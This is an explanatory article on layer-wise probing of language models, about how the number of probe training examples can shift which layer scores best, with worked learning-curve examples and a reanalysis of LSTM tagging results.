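# How the number of training sentences affects layer patterns in probing experiments

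## What a layer-wise probing experiment measures

A probing experiment tests whether a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict some property of a text, such as the tense of its main verb or the truth of its claim, from the internal activations of a language model. The language model's own weights do not change during the experiment. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, in *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, reviewed 274 studies of what language models represent about language and found that 74% used probes of this kind.

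Training one probe at every layer of a model produces a curve of scores over depth, called the layer profile. The layer with the best score on new examples is the peak layer. Claims that a model represents some feature in its middle layers usually rest on such a curve. For instance, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) found in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* that probes for surface properties of a sentence, such as its length, scored lower in deeper layers, while probes for higher-order properties, such as whether two clauses had swapped places, scored highest around the middle. The peak layer also matters to anyone building a detector. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that in seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the best single layer for judging truth was 64 to 80% of the way through the model, and that probing this layer instead of the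 last one reduced the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085.

### Layers, activation vectors and hidden width

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's list using information from the other tokens available to it. A token's list after a given layer is called an activation vector, and its length is the hidden width, d. BERT-base, a much-probed model from 2018, has 12 layers and a hidden width of 768. The model in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) has 42 layers and a width of 3,584. The width is normally the same at every layer of a model, so a probe of a given type has the same number of weights to fit at each layer.

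Predicting a label for a whole sentence requires one vector per sentence, but the model produces one per token. Cheng and colleagues used the last token's vector, because in a left-to-right model only that token has access to the whole sentence. Others average the vectors of all tokens. For a task that labels single words, the word's own vector is enough. This choice is called the readout, and the best one can depend on the number of training examples. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the last token alone worked best with 100 labels, but a learned weighting of the last few tokens beat it with 10,000.

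### One experiment from start to finish

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) includes a small experiment that shows the steps. The experiment tested OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers, and the feature was whether a sentence describes something morally good or bad when no single word reveals the answer.

Reblitz-Richardson started with 200 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two and carry opposite labels. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. Reblitz-Richardson set 40 pairs aside for testing, leaving 160 pairs, or 320 sentences, for training. Each sentence went through the frozen model once, and a script averaged the token vectors at each layer and stored the result. With 400 sentences and 16 layers, this gave 6,400 stored vectors. Reblitz-Richardson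 then trained a separate probe on each layer's vectors from the training sentences and used it to label the 80 held-out sentences. The layer profile is the plot of the 16 accuracies against depth. Reblitz-Richardson read two landmarks from such a profile: the onset layer, where accuracy first reaches 60%, and the peak layer.

In a version of the test that rotated the held-out pairs, layer 7 of the finished model had the highest accuracy, at 85.8%. Guessing would give 50%, and a classifier that saw only which words occurred in the sentence reached 63%.

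The most demanding computation, running the language model, happens once per sentence, and the probes themselves take little compute. Cheng and colleagues needed about an hour per model and task to train probes at all layers on 100,000 sentences. Labelling, rather than computation, limits the size of most probing datasets.

### Probes, splits and scores

A linear probe multiplies each of the d values in the activation vector h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability: p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). It has d + 1 parameters to fit. A task with more than two classes gets one such set of parameters per class. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe places a layer of nonlinear units between the vector and the output, which lets it draw curved boundaries but requires many more weights. For a vector of 768 values, the linear probe has 769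 parameters, while the MLP with 20 hidden units that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used in *On the data requirements of probing* has 15,401.

Some researchers prefer linear probes because they find only what is easy to extract, so a high score reflects the activations more than the classifier. Others prefer MLPs because a model may encode a property in a nonlinear way that a linear probe would miss. Experiments have not settled the question for all tasks. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found no gain from an MLP over a linear probe, even with a million labels, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found a gain of about seven percentage points across layers on a three-way classification of reasoning chains. Reports of a layer profile should therefore include the probe type.

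The labelled examples are normally split into three sets. The training set is used to fit the probe's weights. The validation set, also called the development set, is used to choose when to stop training, how strongly to regularize the probe, and which layer to use. The test set provides the reported score and should not influence any choice. Cheng and colleagues trained each probe for 15 passes over 100,000 sentences, kept the version that did best on 10,000 validation sentences, and scored that version on 10,000 test sentences. *LUMOS* (2026) also uses the development set to choose the layer, and evaluates only that layer's probe on the test set. Experiments with few examples may have no validation set. Reblitz-Richardson had none and identified the peak layer from the test scores, which tends to overstate that layer's performance.

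When data is scarce, experimenters usually use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been used for testing. Related examples have to stay in the same fold, because otherwise near copies of training examples would appear in the test fold. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* therefore groups its folds by the question each example comes from.

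Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is the most common score, but it means little without a baseline. If 80% of the examples share one label, a probe that always predicts that label is 80% accurate. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore plots each layer's accuracy against the share of the most common class. It also reports two scores that unequal class sizes do not inflate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly drawn positive example higher than a randomly drawn negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, the best layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.874 and an AUROC of 0.944, so the probe was doing more than always predicting the most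 common label.

Log loss takes the probe's confidence into account. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A correct answer has a loss of 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 0.51 at p = 0.6, though accuracy counts both the same. The difference matters for layer profiles because accuracy is often near 100%. When it is about 99.9% at every layer, the location of its peak is mostly chance. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes on trained checkpoints of a model had a median accuracy of at least 0.998, too close to perfect to rank 24 layers, and AUROC was no better. The probe's margin, a continuous measure of how far it separates the two classes, still changed between checkpoints.

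Regularisation is any method that keeps a probe from fitting its training examples too closely. The standard method adds a penalty on large weights to the log loss, so training minimises −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ) + α‖w‖², where n is the number of training examples, p(yᵢ) is the probability given to the correct label of example i, and α sets the penalty's strength. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form and tunes α on the development set. Dropout sets random inputs to zero during training, and early stopping cuts training short. The input can also be made smaller. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* compresses 10,752 values per layer, taken from three token positions, to 128. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also listed a smaller training set among these methods, reasoning that a probe needs fewer examples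 to learn a general rule than to memorise words. Reblitz-Richardson's probes used neither a weight penalty nor early stopping.

### Three quantities that share the name "data size"

Training size, n, is the number of labelled examples that train the probe. It was 320 sentences in the experiment on moral valence.

Test size is the number of held-out examples used to score the probe, and it limits how small a difference between layers the experiment can detect. With 80 test sentences, each sentence accounts for 1.25 percentage points of accuracy, so two layers cannot differ by just one point. Adding test sentences doesn't change the probe, but it raises statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. When Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with an older set of word vectors on predicting tense, 1,024 test examples were too few to establish that BERT was better, but 4,096 were enough.

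The third quantity is the amount of text used to train the language model, which is many orders of magnitude larger. OLMo-2 1B had been trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on 39,832 sentences, using activations from ELMo, a model trained on 5.5 billion words. Training on more text changes the model and its activations, and a plot of this effect can look like a plot of the effect of probe training size. Reblitz-Richardson used the same 240 simpler pairs on 37 snapshots of OLMo-2 1B saved during its training. Mean accuracy over the layers rose from 59% at the start to 94% after 4,000 training steps. The probes had the same number of sentences at every snapshot, so the entire gain came from changes in the model.

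The number of training examples depends on the unit counted, such as sentences or labels. A tagging task labels every word, so each sentence yields many examples. In *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), the part-of-speech task had 116,000 training sentences and 2.1 million labelled words, about 18 per sentence. The same sentences gave only 128,000 labelled names of people, places and the like. A separate dataset, for relations between two words in a sentence, had 6,900 sentences and 6,900 labels. Eighteen labels from one sentence are also worth less than 18 from different sentences, because the words share a context and a topic. Published dataset sizes use different units. In their survey of probing datasets, Zhu and colleagues had to count texts for one collection, words for another and pairs for a third.

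### How much training data probes get in practice

The datasets in the same survey range from 183 to about 160,000 examples. The largest is a Finnish part-of-speech dataset. It is counted in words, and 128,000 of them are for training. Work from 2026 covers an even wider range.

| Work | What the probe predicts | Training size |
|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | Moral valence in minimal pairs | 160 pairs (320 sentences) |
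| *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* | Properties of reasoning chains | About 1,600 of 2,000 examples in each fold |
| Tenney and colleagues | Grammatical relation of a word to its head | 13,000 sentences (204,000 labels) |
| Hewitt and Liang | Part of speech | 39,832 sentences, cut to 4,000 and 400 in some runs |
| Cheng and colleagues | Five sentence properties | 100,000 sentences per task |
| *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* | Truth, among other labels | 100 to 1,000,000 labels |

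Much of this variation in training set size comes from how the labels are produced. Cheng and colleagues used SentEval, a public collection of sentence tasks that includes detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. A program can generate any number of examples for that task. Reblitz-Richardson's pairs had to match in length, share most of their words and avoid strongly loaded vocabulary, and they went through about five rounds of rewriting by hand. The subtle features that interest safety researchers tend to need this kind of manual work, so the experiments with the most ambitious claims often have the least training data.

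If a paper reports that probe performance for some feature peaks at layer 7, the peak might move with more training data. Extra sentences may help some layers more than others, and if the learning curves of two layers (held-out error plotted against the number of training sentences) cross, their order reverses. The probe may also have overfitted, meaning that it fitted details of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. A linear probe with more weights than training sentences can usually label all of those sentences correctly, whether or not the layer represents the feature well.

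The peak layer can depend on more than the model. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) counts 617 peaks and defines each by a combination of model, dataset, task, readout and probe type, with scores averaged over three random seeds. In an exploratory analysis of a larger OLMo model, Reblitz-Richardson found that the peak layer also changed with the probe's random seed.

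## Why adding training examples can change which layer scores best

A probe makes held-out errors for two reasons. Some errors remain however many examples it trains on, because the layer lacks the information or holds it in a form that this type of probe cannot use. Other errors arise because the probe has had too few examples to find its best weights. For one layer and a training size n:

held-out error(n) = error floor + excess error(n)

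The floor is the level that the learning curve approaches as n grows. The excess is the curve's height above the floor, which usually shrinks as examples are added. If two layers differ in both terms, the peak can move from the layer with the smaller excess to the layer with the lower floor as n grows.

### Error floor and excess error

In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) trained linear probes on the outputs of 169 image networks to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled dataset. They estimated how much of the error came from the representation and how much from the probe's limited training data. In the recent networks, limited data accounted for more of the error.

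They also describe two extreme cases that separate the terms. If a network turns every picture into the same vector, a probe on that vector does equally badly on training pictures and new ones, so the floor is high and the excess is zero. If the network instead gives every picture its own coordinate, a linear probe can label all its training pictures correctly, but nothing it learns helps it label new ones.

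The floor depends on the probe as well as the layer. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) points out that no transformation of the data can add information about the label. Each transformer layer is computed from the one before, so the full set of token vectors at a deep layer cannot contain more information about the label than the full set at an earlier layer. With unlimited examples and a probe that could compute anything, the raw text would therefore do at least as well as any layer. *How to evaluate word embeddings?* (Jastrzebski, Leśniak and Czarnecki, 2017) similarly argues that word vectors are dispensable given enough training data. Layer profiles can still peak in the middle because real probes are simple, have limited data and often read a single token's vector, which picks up information from other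 tokens as it passes through the layers.

### Two layers whose curves cross

Take a learning curve of this form:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D0/(D + D0)

D is the number of labels, which equals n when each example has one label. With no labels, the error is 0.5, which is chance. D0 is the number of labels at which the probe's error has fallen halfway from chance to the floor, so a small D0 means fast learning.

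Layer A has an error floor of 0.10 and a D0 of 100. Layer B has an error floor of 0.05 and a D0 of 1,000. At 1,000 labels, layer A has 100/1,100 of its initial gap above its error floor left, so its error is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.091 = 0.136. Layer B has half its gap left, so its error is 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.275.

| Labels (D) | Error at layer A | Error at layer B | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.459 | A |
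| 1,000 | 0.136 | 0.275 | A |
| 7,100 | 0.106 | 0.106 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 0.104 | 0.091 | B |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.054 | B |

The two layers have equal error when 0.10 + 40/(D + 100) = 0.05 + 450/(D + 1,000), which simplifies to 0.05D² = 355D. The solutions are D = 0, where both layers are at chance, and D = 7,100, where the curves cross. A team with 1,000 labels would report layer A as the peak and a team with 10,000 would report layer B, even though both probed the same model correctly.

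The curves cross later when the floors are closer together. If layer B's floor were 0.09 instead of 0.05, the curves would cross at 35,900 labels, and layer B could never lead by more than 0.01. Such a late crossing hardly matters to someone building a detector, but it still changes which layer a paper would name as the peak.

It takes results from at least two training sizes to see that one layer may soon overtake another. Between 500 and 1,000 labels, error falls from 0.167 to 0.136 at layer A and from 0.350 to 0.275 at layer B. Layer B still has the higher error, but it is improving more than twice as fast. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) propose reporting both a classifier's error at the training size used and how much that error would change with a different size.

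Layers A and B are invented to illustrate how this curve might apply to individual layers. The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, which fitted it mainly to probes that read all layers at once. The error of single-layer probes fell more gradually. Error can also rise with more data before falling again, as it did with noisy labels in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020), where stronger regularisation reduced the effect. If two layers' error curves rose and fell in this way, they could cross more than once.

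### The parity example

Whitney and colleagues give an artificial example in which the cause of the crossing is easy to follow. Each input is a random string of d bits. A hidden rule selects some positions, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the rule selects the first and third positions, the string 100 has label 1 and 101 has label 0.

The example compares two representations of the string. One is a noisy copy of the label, wrong, say, 10% of the time, and the other is the raw string.

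With the noisy copy, the best strategy is to repeat it. This is right 90% of the time at any training size, so the error rate is already at its minimum of 0.10 and more training examples can't lower it.

When the input is the raw string, each training example gives the learner one equation about which positions the rule selects, and there are d unknowns. Until the learner has d independent equations, several rules fit every example so far but disagree about most new strings. If d is 20, 10 independent examples determine the labels of 2¹⁰ of the 2²⁰ possible strings, about one in a thousand, and the learner has to guess the rest. With 20 independent examples, it can solve the equations and label every string correctly. Random strings provide enough independent equations soon after n passes d. With 30 random examples, the chance that fewer than 20 are independent is below one in a thousand.

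So the probe scores higher on the noisy copy when n is far below d and on the raw string when n is far above d. The raw string contains all the information regardless of n, but the probe needs about d training examples to use it.

The result also depends on the learner. Whitney and colleagues assume one that solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations. A linear probe could not do this. If the rule selects two or more positions, no single bit is correlated with the label, so a linear probe trained on log loss would stay near chance on the raw strings, and the noisy copy would score higher at every training size. Adding training examples may therefore change which of two layers scores higher under one type of probe but not under another.

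### Crossings in real data

Whitney and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures of handwritten digits. They compared the raw pixels, features from a network trained on other pictures, and a compressed code from a network trained to reduce each digit to a few numbers and rebuild it from them. With 60 labelled digits, the compressed code had the lowest validation loss, at 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the features and 1.54 for the pixels. With 31,936 labelled digits, it had the highest loss, at 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the features and 0.10 for the pixels.

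Dubois and colleagues found a larger reversal between two image networks. With all the ImageNet labels, probes reached 76% accuracy on a network called SwAV and 74% on one called MSN. With three labelled pictures per class, they reached 37% on SwAV and 63% on MSN. In each of the five categories of network they examined, the best network with full data differed from the best with three pictures per class.

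These comparisons are between separate networks or kinds of input. Whitney and colleagues also compared the three layers of ELMo, the 2018 language model that Hewitt and Liang probed, on part-of-speech tagging. With 461 examples, the validation losses at layers 0, 1 and 2 were 0.75, 0.74 and 0.87. With 474,838 examples, they were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.09. Layer 1 narrowly had the lowest loss both times, but layers 0 and 2 swapped places. Adding examples can therefore change the order of the other layers without changing which layer scores best.

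The frequency of crossings is better documented for learning algorithms than for layers. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) review one comparison in which the curves for logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, and another in which the curves for logistic regression and a different simple classifier crossed on 7 of 15. The true rates may be higher, since some curves may cross only beyond the largest dataset available. The changes were smaller for word vectors. Jastrzebski and colleagues ranked eight sets of vectors on a range of tasks, and going from 30% to 100% of the training data moved a set by about 0.6 places on average.

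### Why probes learn faster at some layers than at others

Classical theory would predict that adding examples doesn't change which layer scores best, because a linear probe has the same number of weights at every layer. Viering and Loog cite a result that, given enough examples and a classifier of the right form for the data, the expected log loss of a classifier with k parameters trained on n examples is roughly its floor (the loss it approaches with unlimited data) plus k/(2n). A linear probe on BERT-base has 769 parameters, so with 10,000 examples its loss would be about 0.038 above the floor at every layer. The layer with the lowest floor would therefore score best at every n.

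Probing experiments often don't meet the conditions for that result. Many have fewer examples than weights, most use some regularisation, and a linear probe rarely has exactly the right form. Three differences between layers can then affect how fast a probe learns.

#### Information spread over weak directions

A direction is a weighted combination of the d values in an activation vector. Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. A probe needs few examples to learn a label that lines up with a high-variance direction. It needs more when the same information is spread over many low-variance directions, though it may end up just as accurate or better.

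Canatar and colleagues worked out the speeds for kernel regression, a family of methods that includes linear regression with a weight penalty. Averaged over possible training sets, the fitted model recovers this fraction of the label's dependence on a direction:

fraction recovered = nη/(nη + κ)

Here η measures how strongly the activations vary along the direction, and κ is an effective penalty, at least as large as the weight penalty the experimenter sets. If κ is 1, then with 100 examples the model recovers 91% of the signal along a direction with η = 0.1, but only 9% along a direction with η = 0.001. The weaker direction needs 10,000 examples to reach 91%. The recovered fraction has the same shape as the curve in the worked example, with κ/η in place of D0.

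This is a simplification, because κ falls as n grows. With no weight penalty, κ reaches zero once there are more examples than directions, and the strength of a direction then no longer matters. The effect therefore matters most for small datasets and for probes with a fixed penalty. The theory also concerns squared error, while most probes minimise log loss.

Some evidence suggests that layers differ in this way. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures how far apart the activations of true and false statements are, relative to how much they vary within each group. This ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks. In early layers, the main direction that probes picked up separated affirmative sentences from negated ones, while a truth direction that held across both kinds of sentence became stronger in later layers.

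Dubois and colleagues found that the amount of data a probe needed also depended on the representation's effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions along which its vectors vary. Shortening one network's vectors from 1,536 values to 384 lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 77.0% with all the labels, but raised it from 49.6% to 57.9% with three pictures per class. Two layers with vectors of the same length can differ in effective dimensionality, and therefore in how many examples their probes need.

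#### The scale of the activations

A fixed weight penalty restricts probes more at some layers than at others. If the activations at one layer are c times as large as at another but otherwise identical, the probe can produce the same outputs there with weights 1/c as large, which reduces the penalty α‖w‖² by a factor of c². In many transformers, activations grow with depth because each layer adds its output to a running total, so a fixed penalty tends to restrict probes at early layers the most.

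Adding examples can change the size of this bias. Some software adds the penalty to the total loss over all examples, with a setting called C controlling the balance between them. Relative to the average loss, the penalty then has weight α = 1/(2Cn), where n is the number of examples. With C = 1, α is 0.005 at 100 examples and 0.00005 at 10,000. Adding examples therefore also weakens the regularisation, which helps layers with small activations the most.

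In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used C = 1 for the linear probes in their main results, to imitate a developer who has only a handful of examples of the target behaviour and cannot spare any for tuning. They probed one layer per model, so this setting could not distort a comparison of layers, but it could do so in a sweep over all layers.

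A strict penalty hurts some scores more than others. It shrinks the probe's outputs, which makes its probabilities less confident and raises the log loss. Shrinking all outputs equally does not change their order, so this does not affect AUROC. But a strict penalty also keeps the probe from using weak directions, which can lower AUROC too.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* avoids this problem in its single-layer probes by rescaling the activations using the training examples and choosing among eight penalty strengths. Viering and Loog recommend choosing settings like the penalty strength again at every training size, since the best value can depend strongly on that size.

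#### Memorised words

A probe can also score well by memorizing which label goes with which word. This takes many examples, because the probe can only memorize labels for words that appear in its training data.

In a hypothetical task with two equally common labels, each of 5,000 equally frequent words has one fixed label. At one layer, the probe learns a general rule that gives 90% accuracy after a few hundred examples and never improves. At another layer, the probe can only memorise each word's label, and it guesses on words that weren't in its training data. With 500 labelled examples, the training data cover about 10% of the vocabulary, and this second probe is about 55% accurate. With 5,000 examples, coverage is 63% and accuracy is 82%. With 20,000, coverage is 98% and accuracy is 99%. The second layer now scores best, although its probe has learned no general rule about the feature.

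In real text, some words are much more frequent than others, so a real probe would learn the common ones early and the rare ones very slowly. The example also assumes that the test set uses the same vocabulary as the training set. If the test words are all new, the probe can't have memorised them, and its accuracy on the second layer stays at chance.

How much a probe can memorise about individual words at a given layer depends on how easily it can read a word's identity there. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure how readable word identity is, by training a separate probe at each layer to recover the original token from its activation vector. Control tasks, which give words random labels, test memorisation more directly.

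### When the curves do not cross

If one layer has both the lower floor and the faster curve, it leads at every training size. For example, a hypothetical layer C has a floor of 0.05 and a D0 of 50, while layer A has a floor of 0.10 and a D0 of 100. Layer C leads by 0.039 at 10 labels, 0.100 at 100, 0.065 at 1,000 and 0.052 at 10,000. Its lead grows, then shrinks toward 0.05, the difference between the floors.

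If the layers' underlying learning curves never crossed, the same layer would score best at every training size while the scores at all layers improved. The profile could still change shape, since the layers would not all improve by the same amount at the same time. With very few labels, though, every layer would score close to chance, and the measured peak could vary at random.

A layer with a lower floor can lead at every training size even if it is slightly slower. With the formula above, a layer with a floor of 0.05 always beats layer A as long as its D0 is at most 112.5. Models of different sizes often come close to the simple case. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, larger models tended to have both a lower floor and a smaller D0.

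An experiment that finds no crossing may have used too few labels to reach one. Someone who tested layers A and B with 100 to 5,000 labels would see layer A ahead every time, but its lead would shrink from 0.159 at 100 labels to 0.139 at 1,000 and 0.017 at 5,000. A lead that is still shrinking quickly at the largest training size may soon reverse. Layer C's lead over layer A, by contrast, levels off well above zero.

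## Whether the peak moves when sentences are added

The peak layer can move when a probe gets more training sentences. The most direct evidence comes from a 2018 study of small recurrent networks. In more than a third of its comparisons, the best layer was one layer lower with 1% of the training sentences than with all of them, and it was never higher. Direct tests on transformers are hard to find. A large experiment from October 2026 traced how probes improve as the number of labels grows from 32 to a million, but it compared all the layers at only one training size.

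### Three layers at three training sizes

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, studied LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time. Each of their encoders, the networks that turn sentences into vectors, had a layer of word vectors (layer 0) and two LSTM layers above it (layers 1 and 2). A vector at layer 0 depends only on the word itself, while vectors at layers 1 and 2 also depend on the surrounding words. Most of the encoders were trained on 1 to 63 million sentences to do one of four tasks: translate English into German, predict the next word, predict an adjacent sentence, or reproduce the input sentence. Two were untrained and had random weights.

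Zhang and Bowman trained probes to tag each word with either one of 45 parts of speech or one of 1,327 supertags. A supertag describes how a word combines with its neighbours, for instance that a verb needs a subject on its left and an object on its right. Each probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, trained on 100%, 10% or 1% of the training sentences in a corpus of tagged newspaper text. The whole corpus has about 50,000 sentences, including test sentences, so the smallest training set had fewer than 500. That is roughly ten thousand words, or under ten examples per supertag on average.

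The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the encoders. The translation encoder and the language model were each trained on 5 million sentences.

| Encoder and tagging task | Share of training sentences | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, supertags | 100% | 71.5 | 91.6 | 92.2 | 2 |
| | 10% | 69.8 | 88.2 | 88.9 | 2 |
| | 1% | 65.7 | 81.2 | 77.3 | 1 |
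| Language model, supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 2 |
| | 10% | 70.2 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 2 |
| | 1% | 67.1 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 2 |
| Untrained, parts of speech | 100% | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.5 | 1 |
| | 10% | 88.3 | 90.5 | 85.0 | 1 |
| | 1% | 79.1 | 74.5 | 68.7 | 0 |

In the translation encoder, the peak for supertags moved from layer 2 to layer 1 when the training data was cut from 10% to 1%. Going from all the sentences to 1% lowered accuracy by nearly 15 points at layer 2 but only about 10 at layer 1. A team would have concluded that syntax is easiest to read in layer 1 if it had 400 tagged sentences, but in layer 2 if it had 40,000.

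Some of the gaps in the table are small enough to be noise. The two untrained encoders differ only in their random weights, so the differences between their scores give a rough measure of noise. The largest difference was 0.2 points with all the data, 0.9 with 10% and 1.1 with 1%. By this measure, the translation encoder's layer 2 really was ahead with all the data (by 0.6 points), and so was its layer 1 with 1% (by 3.9), but the 0.7-point lead at 10% could be noise. In the language model, layer 2 led at every size, but by only 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 points. None of these leads exceeds the noise estimate for its data size, so it is safer to treat the two layers as tied throughout.

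The same caution applies to the language models trained on more text. With all the tagged data, layer 2 led on supertags by 0.2 points in the model trained on 15 million sentences and by 0.1 points in the model trained on 63 million. With 1% of the tagged data, it trailed layer 1 by 0.9 and 1.0 points. The peak nominally moved in both models, but none of these differences is larger than the noise.

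The yardstick is based on one pair of encoders, and it leaves out the variation from drawing a different 1% of the sentences. That variation seems to be larger than the yardstick. With 1% of the data, layer 2 of the translation encoder scored 77.3%, while layer 2 of a similar encoder trained on only 1 million sentences scored 79.1%, even though the first encoder was better with all the data. Part of the 3.9-point gap may therefore come from an unlucky draw of sentences. However, the smaller translation encoder also shifts in the same direction. Its layer 2 led by 0.2 points with all the data, and its layer 1 led by 1.9 points with 1%.

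### The best layer in all thirty encoders

The appendix of Zhang and Bowman lists scores for 30 encoders on both tasks, which gives 60 pairs of layer profiles, each pairing a profile from 100% of the data with one from 1%. The best layer was the same in 36 pairs, and in 22 it was one layer lower with 1% of the data. The other two pairs include a tie.

The peak moved more often for parts of speech than for supertags. For supertags, 20 of the 30 encoders peaked at layer 1 with all the data, and all 20 still did with 1% of it. The other ten peaked at layer 2 with all the data. With 1%, six of those peaked at layer 1, one had a tie, and three stayed at layer 2. For parts of speech, the peak moved in 16 of the 30 encoders, usually from layer 1 to the word vectors at layer 0.

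Twelve of the 22 shifts pass the noise test: the best layer led by more than 0.2 points with all the data, and the new best layer led by more than 1.1 points with 1% of it. Ten of the twelve are part-of-speech profiles whose peak fell back to layer 0, all from untrained encoders or encoders trained to predict or reproduce sentences. The other two are supertag profiles, one from the translation encoder in the table and one from a left-to-right language model.

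The clear shifts happened mostly in encoders whose upper layers were poor at the task. The two-way language models, the best encoders overall, had no shift that passes the test. We would expect this if probes learn fastest where the network already represents a property in a convenient form.

These 60 comparisons aren't independent, because the encoders share their training text and the probes share their tagged sentences. A quirk in the 1% sample could have shifted many of them in the same direction. Layer 0 may also have had a small advantage with little data. Its vectors had 500 values in most of the encoders, compared with 1,000 at the other layers, so its probe had fewer weights to fit. With only three layers, the experiment can't show how far a peak would move in a network with 30 or 80 layers. Whitney and colleagues compared two training sizes for ELMo, another LSTM network, and its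 best layer was the same at both.

### Why untrained encoders looked good

When trained on all the probing data, a probe on layer 1 of an untrained encoder tagged parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for the same probe on a language model that had learned from 63 million sentences. When the probes were trained on 1% of that probing data, layer 1 accuracy fell to 74.5% for the untrained encoder and 94.8% for the language model. Even the untrained encoder's best layer reached only 79.1% with that little data, less than the 81.8% achieved by giving each word its most common tag in the training data.

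Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising. A random LSTM mixes its input words into a vector from which they can still be recovered. Given enough examples, a probe can memorise which tag goes with particular combinations of neighbouring words. To test this, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict the word a fixed number of positions away, choosing from about 1,000 moderately common words. Probes did better on the untrained encoders than on any trained one. The untrained encoders retained more information about nearby words, so the trained encoders' advantage in tagging must have come from something else.

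This also explains why the untrained profile changes shape. At layer 0 the probe's only input is the word, so it can't do much better than guessing each word's most common tag, which is right about 90% of the time with all the data. It gets fairly close to that limit with few examples. Layer 1 adds information about neighbouring words, which allows a higher score, but the probe needs to be trained on many word combinations to reach it. With 1% of the sentences, it has too few combinations to learn from, and accuracy falls steadily from layer 0 to layer 2.

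When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained encoder's layer profile resembles that of a trained one. One translation encoder, trained on 5 million sentences without an attention mechanism, scored 90.2%, 95.8% and 92.9% on parts of speech at layers 0, 1 and 2. The untrained encoder scored 90.2%, 93.7% and 90.5%. Both profiles peak at layer 1, and Zhang and Bowman suggest that the architecture alone may put the peak there. When the probe is trained on 1% of the data, the translation encoder still peaks at layer 1, with 91.7%, but the untrained one peaks at layer 0. In this case the smaller training set reveals more about what the encoder learned, so the profile with the most data is not always the most informative.

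### Layer sweeps in transformers

Many researchers have probed transformers layer by layer, some on a very large scale. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models. Their main comparisons vary the model, the dataset, the layer and the point inside the layer that supplies the probe's input vector.

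The best depth differed between datasets, but the datasets differ in content as well as size, so this alone doesn't show an effect of training size. In a more controlled experiment, they trained probes on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, and tested them on versions with noise, blur or altered contrast. The best layer moved earlier in the network as the damage to the test images got worse. The models and training images stayed the same, so the peak can move even when nothing about the probe's training changes.

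Less training data also favoured lower layers in the LSTMs, but for a different reason. The LSTM probes had too little data to learn from, whereas the image probes had enough but were tested on images that no longer looked like the ones they had learned from.

Most probing experiments read the vector that leaves a layer. Odonnat and colleagues also found that, in vision models, this vector gave the highest accuracy in only 5.9% of 270 combinations of model and dataset, while a vector from inside the layer's feedforward network did so in 64.8%. Two experiments on the same model can therefore give different peak layers because they read different vectors, so training size is only one of the things to compare when published peaks disagree.

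### Probes with 32 to a million labels

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* trained probes on 20 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The models came from five families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The six tasks included judging whether a statement is true and whether a request is harmful. The paper trained each probe on training sets of ten sizes, between 32 and a million labels, with three random draws of the training data, and tested it on 36,000 examples.

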